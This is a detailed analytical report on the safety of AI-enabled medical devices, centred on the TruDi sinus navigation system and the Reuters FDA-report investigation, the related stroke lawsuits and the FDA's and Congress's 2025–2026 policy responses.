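Surgical navigation systems were injuring patients before TruDi existed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) relayed an FDA safety notice from June of that year about systems that, like TruDi, track instruments without a rigid frame fixed to the patient's head. The FDA knew of inaccuracies that had led to deaths, serious injuries and abandoned operations. It believed that many factors contributed and that no one system carried more risk than the others.

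*Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) examined MAUDE reports on sinus navigation systems of all makes, starting in 2018. It found 1,565 reports describing 1,857 events. The system was imprecise in 427 events and had trouble sensing an instrument or the patient in another 277. Most of the study period came before TruDi's AI features went on sale, so reports of a system misplacing an instrument were common without them.

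Of the 1,857 events, 23 (1.2%) were complications in patients. For TruDi after 2021, Reuters' counts suggest a share closer to 10%. TruDi's errors may have been more dangerous than those of other systems, but the percentage also depends on how many harmless faults a company reports. A maker that reports every frozen screen will have a lower share of injuries than one that reports little except injuries, even if their products are equally safe. The two sources may also have counted injuries differently.

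The comparison weakens the case against AI because it shows that the most common complaint about TruDi, a wrong instrument position, has ordinary causes. It does not rule AI out, because it leaves open whether TruDi produced more of these errors after 2021 than similar systems did in the same years. A researcher could begin to answer that by comparing yearly MAUDE counts for TruDi and rival systems, but would also need sales figures.

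### How other outlets retold the counts

Reuters called the TruDi reports "unconfirmed" and wrote that AI's role in the events was unclear. But it put the two totals side by side without adjusting for the longer second period or mentioning how many operations surgeons had performed. Some outlets read the totals as a measure of the device's performance.

In its headline for *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, Tom's Hardware gave the rise as "from eight to 100 incidents". It cautioned in the article that the reports did not prove AI was the cause, but its headline counted every report as a malfunction, including the injury report among the first eight.

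A summary at the top of de Boer's *AI Enters the Operating Room* went further, stating that the AI upgrade "triggered 1,250% increase in FDA injury reports". Reuters counted at least 10 injured people, so most of the 100 reports may not have involved an injury. A rise from 8 to 100 is an increase of 1,150%, not 1,250%. The summary used the word "triggered" although Reuters had said the reports could not establish a causal link. De Boer also wrote that companies test their AI for hallucinations and compared this to asking a fox to guard the henhouse. The Reuters article described FDA scientists, not companies, working on hallucinations.

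Reuters made a similar mistake when it said that early recalls of AI-enabled devices ran at about twice the usual "recall rate". The study by Lee and colleagues had compared the share of recalls that came early. Tom's Hardware then reported that AI devices had twice the recall rate of other devices.

### The count for all listed AI devices

Reuters also searched for reports on every device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products, which then had 1,357 entries. It found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. Of these, at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

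The total is small, at about 290 reports a year for a group of devices that includes whole MRI scanners. The FDA says it now receives more than two million device reports a year. But a low count is poor evidence of safety, because some AI failures, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, rarely lead to a report.

The 8% figure doesn't measure how many reports involved AI errors. It includes software problems that aren't mistakes by a trained model, such as frozen screens and lost files. It also leaves out some AI errors, because a nurse who writes that a monitor missed an irregular heartbeat may not mention software. To count the AI errors, somebody would have to read each report and often ask the maker for more detail.

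The count of 1,401 reports very probably leaves out TruDi, the device at the center of the investigation, because TruDi is missing from the FDA's list. If so, the 100 TruDi reports are in addition to the 1,401.

Reuters did not say how the reports were spread across products. In the earlier study by Babic and colleagues, two products accounted for 63% of the reports on AI-enabled devices. If the reports Reuters counted are similarly concentrated, the total reflects the reporting habits of a few companies more than the condition of AI devices in general.

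### Sonio Detect and Medtronic's heart monitors

Two cases in the investigation involved more direct complaints about AI. One concerned Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyze fetal ultrasound images. A report to the FDA stated that its AI algorithm was faulty and "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report did not mention harm to any patient.

The Reuters article dates this report to June 2025 in the text but to June 2022 under a displayed quotation. The 2025 date is much more likely because the FDA did not clear Sonio Detect until 2023.

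Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to take any action. Mislabeling can be a safety issue, though, because a clinician could believe that an examination had covered an organ when it had not. How likely that is depends on how often the program mislabels structures and how carefully someone checks its labels, and the passage Reuters quoted includes neither. Any such program will mislabel some images, so a single complaint isn't enough to distinguish an occasional mistake from a faulty product. The lack of an FDA request for action doesn't settle the matter either. The health department's spokesperson did not answer Reuters' questions about Sonio Detect.

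The other case concerned Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin to record irregular heart rhythms. At least 16 reports claimed that AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, and none mentioned an injury.

Medtronic uses AI in these monitors to reduce false alerts, which can leave doctors with fewer recordings of normal heartbeats to review. But a filter that removes false alerts will sometimes remove a true one. If 600 of a clinic's 1,000 alerts are false, a filter might remove 450 of those and 4 true alerts. That would save the clinic a lot of work, but doctors might never see the abnormal rhythms that triggered those 4 alerts. Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that its AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms and pauses.

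The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

Medtronic's conclusion comes from its own review, and Reuters did not report any outside check. If the company is right, most of these reports provide little evidence about its AI. But a display fault can matter to a patient as much as an AI error, because in both cases the doctor may not see the abnormal rhythm. As with TruDi, calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many recordings the AI had processed.

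### The Ralph lawsuit

Both lawsuits over TruDi concern balloon sinuplasties that the same surgeon, Marc Dean, performed in Texas. In this operation, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus so that it can drain.

Dean operated on Erin Ralph in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022, according to *Incident 1436* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean and that damage to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. Her stroke became apparent after she left the hospital. According to a fundraising page, she spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain. More than a year later, she said she was still in therapy and found it hard to walk without a brace.

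Ralph at first considered other causes besides the AI. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), the opinion that denied her a deposition of Acclarent before she sued, lists three possible causes she was investigating: Dean might have been negligent, a doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread a signal or failed to pass it on, or the navigation system might have been defective. A representative of the monitoring company testified that everything seemed to be working properly. Ralph's lawyer told the court that, according to Dean's records, the surgeon "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

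If that statement describes the records accurately, it supports the claim that something misled Dean, but it does not show that the AI did. Reuters could not check the statement because a court order keeps the records confidential. A surgeon could be unaware of a nearby artery because the screen showed the instrument in the wrong place, because TruSeg had drawn the artery in the wrong place and gave no warning, or because the surgeon misjudged the anatomy while the system worked correctly.

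Her lawyer's theory was that the AI mapped the sinus and showed the surgeon where he was inside it, and might be making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy. This treats the magnetic tracking and the AI package as one system. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* described the AI package as an aid to planning and navigation for use with TruDi. An error in the predicted anatomy would fit the theory, but an error in the instrument's position would probably have a cause other than the AI.

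Some of what her lawyer told the court about the AI was also inaccurate or incomplete. He said Acclarent had added it "a couple of years" before the operation, but the company had announced the AI features less than nine months before. He also cited a recall as a sign of trouble with the AI. He may have meant the recall of September 2023, but the public record of that recall did not mention AI.

Ralph had until 21 June 2024 to sue Acclarent, and she feared that federal law might block her claim. Federal law bars many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, but far fewer over devices that went through 510(k), as TruDi did. She sued Acclarent and others in Dallas County in 2024. In January 2025 her lawyers filed a motion asking the court to make Dean, the surgeon, hand over evidence. They described Dean as a "nonparty", meaning that Dean was not a defendant.

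### The Fernihough lawsuit

Donna Fernihough's operation took place on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). She had a stroke the same day. She sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth, alleging that a carotid artery "blew" and that blood sprayed onto an Acclarent representative who was watching.

Her suit makes more specific claims about how the AI came to market than Reuters reported from Ralph's. It alleges that Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool". According to the suit, company officials approached Dean about the plan, and Dean warned them of problems they needed to solve first. Acclarent then allegedly lowered its safety standards to release the technology quickly and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it.

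If Dean gave that warning, Acclarent knew of a possible danger before the launch, which would make the case against it much stronger. Reuters could not establish whether Dean did. The supporting material that Fernihough's lawyers submitted is confidential under a court order, and Hopkins did not respond to a request for comment.

The meaning of the 80% goal depends on what the company was measuring. If the software had to identify 80% of structures correctly, it could get one in five wrong, which would be unacceptable for a warning system near the brain. But developers often measure how much the software's outline of an organ overlaps with an expert's. If the software outlines a 5 mm wide artery at the right size but 0.8 mm too far to one side, the two outlines overlap by about 80%. An error of 0.8 mm still matters where the bone is less than a millimeter thick, but it is smaller than the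 2 mm error in TruDi's own tracking specification. The finished software may also have done better or worse than the goal.

### The surgeon's payments from Acclarent

Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, according to Open Payments, the federal database of company payments to doctors. At least $135,000 of this related to TruDi. At a hearing in Ralph's case, her lawyer called Dean the company's highest-paid consultant and researcher. Integra told Reuters that Dean was no longer a TruDi consultant and that its payments after buying Acclarent were for meals. Dean's lawyer declined to comment, citing patient privacy and the lawsuits.

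The payments make Dean's account harder to assess. A consultant who helped to develop a product may know its faults better than other surgeons do. But Dean had a financial reason to praise TruDi while consulting for Acclarent, and now has a reason to blame it for the injuries, because surgical error is another possible explanation. Documents from before the operations, such as an email containing the alleged warning, would therefore be stronger evidence than anything Dean says now.

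Both patients also had the same surgeon, so their cases point less strongly to the device than two similar injuries under different surgeons at different hospitals would. The surgeon's technique or the way a particular system was set up could be a common factor, though nothing public shows that either was at fault. Reuters counted both strokes among the injuries in the FDA reports, so the lawsuits are not separate evidence.

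### The companies' defenses and the state of the cases

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. This could be important in court because Texas law generally protects sellers from liability for defects in products they did not make, with some exceptions. FDA records partly support Acclarent's claim, because they name another Johnson & Johnson company as the manufacturer of version 2. But Acclarent announced the AI package as its own technology. In Ralph's case it also offered to identify the supplier of the AI, which suggests that a third company may share responsibility. Bishop asked how courts will divide liability among the supplier of an AI component, the manufacturer that adopts it and the doctor who uses it.

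Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It also said there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI to any injury.

The first part of this is too strong, because most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons a wrong position, which is a claim about what the device did. Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. But evidence is lacking partly because of the product's design, since the version of TruDi in use at the time of both operations could not archive patient data.

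Both cases were ongoing in February 2026. As of December 2026, there was no public report of a trial, a settlement or a ruling on whether TruDi's AI contributed to either stroke.

The law firm Morgan & Morgan has advertised for TruDi patients, and more claims may follow. But its *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* describes TruDi in places as a system for placing screws and rods in the spine, and lists misplaced implants among the injuries. Such advertising could produce new FDA reports, some of them about the wrong device, which would make any rise in the TruDi count after February 2026 even harder to interpret than the rise before it.

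### What is known about AI's part in the injuries

Public records document the number of reports, the launch of the AI features before both operations, the payments to Dean and a tracking fault in TruDi's software that led to a recall. No one disputes that Ralph and Fernihough sued over strokes that followed sinus surgery. The allegations are that TruDi misled Dean, that it did so because of AI, and that Acclarent ignored a warning and rushed the product to market.

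For the AI to have contributed to a stroke, the system in the operating room must have had the AI features, and Dean must have used them. The features must also have produced a wrong label or path, or failed to give a warning, and Dean must have relied on them at the moment of the injury. No public information establishes any of these conditions for either patient. A balloon sinuplasty does not require the AI features, since a surgeon can follow the instrument's position on the ordinary scan, as TruDi users did before 2021.

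Even less is public about the other reported injuries. Reuters did not report which software version each hospital was running or whether anyone had turned on TruSeg or TruPath. Some of this information for Ralph and Fernihough may be in the surgical records and company documents that the two courts have kept confidential.

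## 2026: the FDA's response and its policy on AI devices

In January 2026, the FDA let more software for doctors and consumers onto the market without review. But in April it refused to exempt a large group of radiology programs from 510(k) review, and in August it asked for ideas on how to regulate generative AI. The Reuters article appeared in February, and the Department of Health and Human Services replied to it only in general terms.

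### The department's reply to Reuters

The department's spokesperson, Andrew Nixon, told Reuters that AI devices face the same rigorous standards as any other product, Tuoi Tre News reported.

This may be true, but it does not answer the criticism. Alexander Everhart had objected that the usual standard, substantial equivalence, is a poor fit for AI, and the former FDA scientists worried about who was left to apply it. A reviewer can apply the same standard and still miss a flaw that a specialist would have found.

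The department's refusal to discuss compliance matters also leaves open whether the FDA was investigating TruDi.

Coverage of the FDA's AI policy through November 2026 mentions no recall, warning letter or safety notice on TruDi, Sonio Detect or Medtronic's LINQ monitors since the Reuters article. The FDA may still have acted, because articles about policy could easily leave out action on a single product and the agency does not announce every inspection.

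### The January 2026 guidance on advice and wellness software

In January, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which advises health professionals, and on general wellness products. Congress had partly excluded both kinds of software from device regulation in 2016.

The FDA previously treated decision support software as a device if it gave the doctor a single recommendation. Makers can now sell such software without review if it meets the agency's other criteria, according to a STAT article quoted by the blog Discoveries in Health Policy. AdvaMed had urged the FDA to make such a change.

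Suppose a program reads a patient's record and lists three antibiotics suitable for a kidney infection, with the reasons for each. Under the old policy, the maker might have been able to sell that program without clearance, but not a version that named only the best antibiotic. The old policy made some sense, because a doctor who gets one answer is more likely to accept it without thinking than a doctor who has to choose. But sometimes only one answer is good, and adding two worse ones to avoid regulation doesn't help the patient.

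STAT also reported that the change appears to allow unregulated generative AI for some medical tasks, such as summarizing a radiologist's findings. If a summary drops the word "no" from "no sign of bleeding", the patient could get the wrong treatment. The doctor could catch the error by reading the full report, but summaries are meant to save doctors from having to do that.

The FDA also loosened some restrictions on which digital tools count as wellness products, MedTech Dive reported. The Congressional Research Service described the two updates as "somewhat deregulatory". Some generative AI was already on sale without review. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added a feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalized wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need a premarket submission.

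The guidance probably saves the FDA's AI reviewers little work. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of AI-enabled devices, and by law the FDA still regulates software that analyzes medical images or signals from the body, such as heart rhythms. All three products at the center of the Reuters article would therefore still have needed review under the new policy.

The greater effect is on what the FDA learns about injuries and malfunctions, because makers of software that is not a device have no duty to report them to the agency. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". As more medical AI falls outside FDA regulation, reports in MAUDE will cover a smaller share of the harm it does.

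### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In January 2021, days before leaving office, the first Trump administration proposed ending 510(k) review for broad classes of devices, including AI that helps doctors find disease on scans. Radiology societies objected, and the Biden administration put the plan under review, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

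Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading X-rays and CT scans, revived part of the idea when it petitioned the FDA through a consultancy, Rubrum Advising, on 22 October 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The Federal Register notice (2025) lists four types of software: programs that mark suspicious areas on an image, programs that help judge whether an area is cancer, programs that do both, and programs that move urgent scans up the radiologist's list.

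The exemption would have applied only to companies that already had a clearance. For the urgent-scan programs, the clearance had to be for software of the same type, but for the others, any of the three types was enough. A company with a cleared program for spotting lung nodules could therefore have sold a new one for judging breast lesions without a 510(k).

In exchange, the company would have had to monitor the new program's performance after sale and supply it only to sites that trained their staff to use it. The main users would have had to be able to read the images without its help. The program would have had to give users on-screen access to its instructions and let hospitals export its results, which they need in order to check its accuracy. The existing rules on manufacturing quality and adverse event reports would still have applied.

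The petition's central argument was that a clearance shows "proficiency in processes" that a company will also use for its later products, according to *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. Harrison.ai also argued that American patients were missing out. Its *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks.

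### Objections to the petition

Forty-eight companies, organizations and individuals commented, and most opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that it would let entirely new programs enter use without review, not just small changes to existing products. Those programs could include ones built on novel designs or new sources of data.

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, said its members feared that many exempt products might arrive at once and exceed the FDA's "practical capacity" to find and correct problems. Some companies might also register a product under the wrong category without a reviewer seeing it first. STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) noted that the proposal relied on surveillance after sale that the FDA had recognized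 as inadequate.

The college also expected that hospitals would have to do much of the checking without being paid for it. Large hospitals might manage, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. They would also have less information before buying, because the FDA would not publish 510(k) summaries for exempt products. Those summaries are the main public source on how well these programs perform.

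If the FDA granted the petition, the college wanted manufacturers to supply only hospitals that sent performance data to an independent national registry. It did not ask the agency to reject the petition outright. Requiring hospitals to share this data would have dealt with accuracy drifting unnoticed better than the petition did, because someone outside the company could compare results across hospitals. The college runs such a registry, so it had both expertise and a stake in the proposal.

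### Why the FDA refused

By law, the FDA must answer a petition of this kind within 180 days of receiving it, or the exemption takes effect automatically. The deadline for this petition was around 20 April 2026. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April in a 16-page letter.

In the letter, the FDA rejects the idea that a company's earlier clearance shows that its next product will be sound. Its best evidence, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, came from the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years in one category of this software. Reviewers had put every one of them on hold at some point, always at least partly because of problems with the performance tests or the results. In many cases, the company already had a clearance for similar software.

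Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA should reconsider its requirements. The figure doesn't show whether those requirements are reasonable. But the petition depended on the claim that one clearance predicts good testing of the next product, and by the FDA's standards it does not. The figure also shows how much the agency relies on reviewers who can recognize a poor test of AI, expertise it lost in 2025.

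Another dispute was over whether radiologists would notice if a program went wrong. The FDA can exempt a device more easily if users can readily detect a harmful change in it, and the petition argued that radiologists can, because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that when a program marks a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a cancer from a false alarm without a biopsy, so the patient may have the procedure before anyone knows the program was wrong.

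The petition had also cited the small number of adverse events linked to these programs. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the FDA answered that failures such as false positives are not recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews may be one reason for the low numbers. The first point also applies to the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted. The FDA has in effect acknowledged that a low count in MAUDE is a poor measure of a diagnostic program's accuracy.

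Finally, the FDA objected that each manufacturer would decide for itself what monitoring its product needed, and that the agency would have no way to judge the plan. It called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that these do not solve its main problem, the cost of the evidence. The company would rather test a program alone than run studies of how radiologists read with and without it. The college thought this might be reasonable if the program's only users were doctors who can read the images unaided. But testing the program alone cannot show whether doctors accept its mistakes, which can lead even an expert to abandon a correct reading.

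An exemption would have saved only a small share of the FDA's device review work. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey. At the average of 104 staff hours per 510(k), those reviews would have taken about 26,500 hours, or nearly 13 staff-years, which is less than 1% of the work in the device review program. AI reviews may take longer than average, but the petition covered only some kinds of radiology AI. The saving would have mattered more to the few specialists involved, though they would probably have had to investigate when an exempt product failed.

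Mintz pointed out that the petition's reasoning could apply to almost any Class II device, which would mean that the refusal protected much more than radiology.

### The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. A department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices but none with generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, counts one, a program from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's program as a conversational layer over a fixed medical protocol.

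The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

Chatbots are difficult to evaluate because they have no fixed set of inputs. A company can learn a good deal about the liver software described earlier from a few hundred test scans. But patients can describe chest pain to a chatbot in countless ways, and the same description may get a different answer the next day. The FDA wrote that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its usual approach, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

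### Judging risk by independence and consequences

The FDA proposes to judge each function by how independently it acts and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions only provide information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Functions at the next level recommend a specific action, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act with no supervision. The examples in this table are the FDA's, as Innolitics reports them.

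| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Use hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A maker could not lower the risk of such advice by adding "talk to your doctor". The FDA might also put software for patients higher on the scale, because patients are less able to spot an error. It would count excessive caution as a failure, since a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

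The scheme is a sensible way to decide where to apply the most scrutiny, but the FDA left out much of what a company would need to use it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's paper does not explain how the scale relates to Classes I, II and III or how much evidence each level requires. The FDA's paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices.

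Mosaic, part of the radiology group Radiology Partners, has asked the FDA to clarify when AI models that interpret medical images count as devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. Mosaic argues that a model built and sold for diagnosis is a device even if the hospital later adjusts it.

### Benchmarks, then tests closer to real care

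The FDA calls its proposed review method "competency-based" and compares it to the training and examination of doctors. A company would first run its device through benchmarks, large sets of test cases that involve no patients. These would cover ten areas, including whether the device recognizes an emergency, expresses uncertainty, stays within its intended use, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the general-purpose AI model inside it.

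Benchmarks may not predict how a device does with real patients, so the next step would be clinical confirmation. The FDA lists five methods:

- running the device on records of past patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review by clinicians of its handling of real cases
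- a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial

Not every device would need a prospective study.

A company developing a chatbot that tells callers with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department could test it on 1,000 calls to a nurse line without using its advice, then compare that advice with each caller's eventual diagnosis. If 5% of the callers had an emergency, the test would include only about 50 emergencies. If the chatbot missed one of them, its measured miss rate would be 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. To be 95% confident that the chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies, the company would need about 300 emergencies without a single miss, which means about 6,000 calls.

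The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes. Sample size matters because the errors that worry doctors most are rare, so a study of ordinary size will provide little information about them.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The paper suggests that the company could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians check a sample of the device's real outputs, or track the device's results for signs of decline.

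Repeating the benchmarks would catch a change in the AI model, which is a danger because many companies build on models from outside suppliers who may update them without warning. It would not catch a change in the patients or the hospital. The bleeding detector described earlier stayed the same while the scanners changed, so it would have scored just as well on the old test scans. A clinician who checked a sample of recent cases would have been more likely to notice the bleeds it missed.

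Innolitics favors the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to companies that would save money this way, but the argument has merit. Its weakness is that patients bear the risk until monitoring finds a problem, and monitoring helps only if someone has the power and time to act on the findings.

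Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing law but the FDA may need new authority for those on monitoring. Lenz, who advises device companies at a specialist law firm, also notes that the FDA has offered, in guidance on other devices, to accept less certainty before sale in return for data collected afterwards, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

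The FDA refused Harrison.ai's radiology petition in April, but that does not rule out the trade described in the August paper. Harrison.ai wanted monitoring to replace the FDA's review, while the August paper would keep the review and accept less evidence. In either case, the FDA would need people who could recognize a weak monitoring plan.

The agency is already trying something similar on a small scale in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from ordinary use without first getting authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

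Binding policy may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, then issued the main guidance years later.

### Comments on the paper

The FDA received hundreds of comments by the 19 October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Hospitals and other providers argued that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association had taken a similar position on monitoring AI the year before.

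Developers do know their software best, but, as with the bleeding detector, they could not measure its accuracy without the hospitals' diagnoses.

The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Few people would disagree, and the FDA's two-part scale is already an attempt at such oversight.

The most specific criticism came from a business group, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports judging devices by independence and consequences, but not if this creates an unofficial system of device classes alongside the one in law. It also warns that a sharp jump in requirements between "information" and "advice" would lead companies to design products that fall just on the easier side. The January guidance, with its former distinction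 between one recommendation and several, suggests this worry is realistic.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that helps a patient prepare questions for a later appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today, but the FDA's second measure, the consequences of an error, already accounts for that difference.

### Whether the FDA can test "competency"

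The word "competency" has also caused legal trouble. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors, and the FDA regulates the products that doctors use. If the FDA certified software as fit to practice medicine in general, its role would be closer to that of the states, and a company might face two regulators that disagree about what its software may do.

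The Chamber wants the FDA to drop the idea of general competence and test each device on the tasks it is sold for. The agency's proposal is already close to this, since it would choose benchmarks according to a device's intended use. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the testing that device makers do now, under new names. If so, the legal risk comes mainly from the comparison with doctors, and the FDA could remove much of it by describing the tests in its usual terms. Legal doubt would remain for software that diagnoses and treats patients with no doctor involved.

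### The FDA's leaders and its capacity

Martin Makary was still FDA commissioner in April 2026. By August, when the agency published the discussion paper, Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, according to an FDA press release. Michelle Tarver, to whom the Chamber addressed its comments in October, remained director of CDRH. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which had lost three leaders in a year, had a new director, Rick Abramson. Aguilar had reported in April that the center's new head once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary, but the FDA's rejection of that company's petition was thorough.

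None of the three policy decisions gave the FDA more people to review AI. Staffing depends on recruitment and funding. According to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the agency asked Congress for $7.2 billion for fiscal 2027, about 3.3% more than the year before, but this covers food and drugs as well as devices.

The January guidance reduces the FDA's workload, but mostly by removing software from its oversight. The refusal of the petition leaves the workload unchanged. The discussion paper has so far increased it, because staff have hundreds of comments to read.

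Two ideas in the paper could eventually make reviews quicker. If companies used shared benchmarks, a reviewer could compare a new device with earlier ones without first assessing each company's test. The FDA also proposes a confidential file in which the developer of a general-purpose AI model could describe how it trained the model and where the model fails. Reviewers could consult the same file for every device built on that model. Submitting the file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

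Closer monitoring of AI devices after sale would give FDA staff more work. If 50 companies each sent the agency results four times a year, staff would have 200 sets to examine, and results showing a decline in accuracy would be useful only if someone noticed the decline.

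## 2026: what Congress did

The FDA depends on Congress for any new legal powers over AI devices and for most of the money to hire more reviewers. There is no public record of a member of Congress responding to the Reuters article with a letter, a hearing or a bill.

Lawmakers acted on the same problems, but for other reasons. A House hearing on AI, an order to the FDA to report on its powers and a bill on recalls all came before the Reuters article. A Senate committee published a report on the FDA eight days after the article, probably too soon to have been prompted by it. In July, Congressman Frank Pallone asked for an audit of how the FDA had paid for its layoffs. His letter cites an April 2025 Reuters story about the firings, but not the investigation of AI devices.

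Some experts already thought Congress was too passive. In January 2026, Roll Call reported in *Top-down approach has Congress AWOL on FDA, experts say* that Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had appeared before Congress only once since his confirmation in March 2025, for a routine budget hearing. Joshua Sharfstein, a senior FDA official under President Obama, said that similar cuts at that time would have led to a hearing "very quickly". The health department replied that the FDA engaged with Congress as the law requires and had met its 2025 user-fee targets.

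### The House hearing of September 2025

On 3 September 2025, the health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI in health care. Andrew Ibrahim, chief clinical officer of Viz.ai, sympathized with the FDA for having to evaluate a technology "they're not really designed to evaluate right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025). Viz.ai sells AI-enabled medical devices, so it knows the review process well and would benefit from an easier one.

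The hearing was not mainly about device safety. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) lists submissions from the biotechnology, consumer electronics, insurance and hospital industries, and the biotechnology paper is about AI in drug development.

The hearing changed no rules. Ibrahim advised Congress to redesign the FDA's reviews for AI, but Acclarent probably launched TruDi's 2021 features without a new review. A redesign would have helped with TruDi only if Acclarent had also been required to submit those features.

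### The order to report on new powers

Two months later, alongside the FDA's funding for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the agency 90 days to assess its existing legal powers and report any changes it needed to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House took up the funding bill on 12 November 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), and President Trump signed it that night. The report was therefore due around 10 February 2026, the day after Reuters published its investigation.

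There is no public sign that the FDA replied to Congress's order. The Congressional Research Service described the order in June, four months after the deadline, without mentioning a reply. The FDA may have sent one to the committees privately. But according to the GAO, the agency was still evaluating in July which powers it might need, so any earlier reply had probably not settled that question.

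The order was narrower than the GAO's 2024 recommendation, which covered AI oversight in general. It also let the FDA answer that it needed no changes. Among other relevant powers, the agency can already order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A navigation system used next to the carotid arteries could well qualify.

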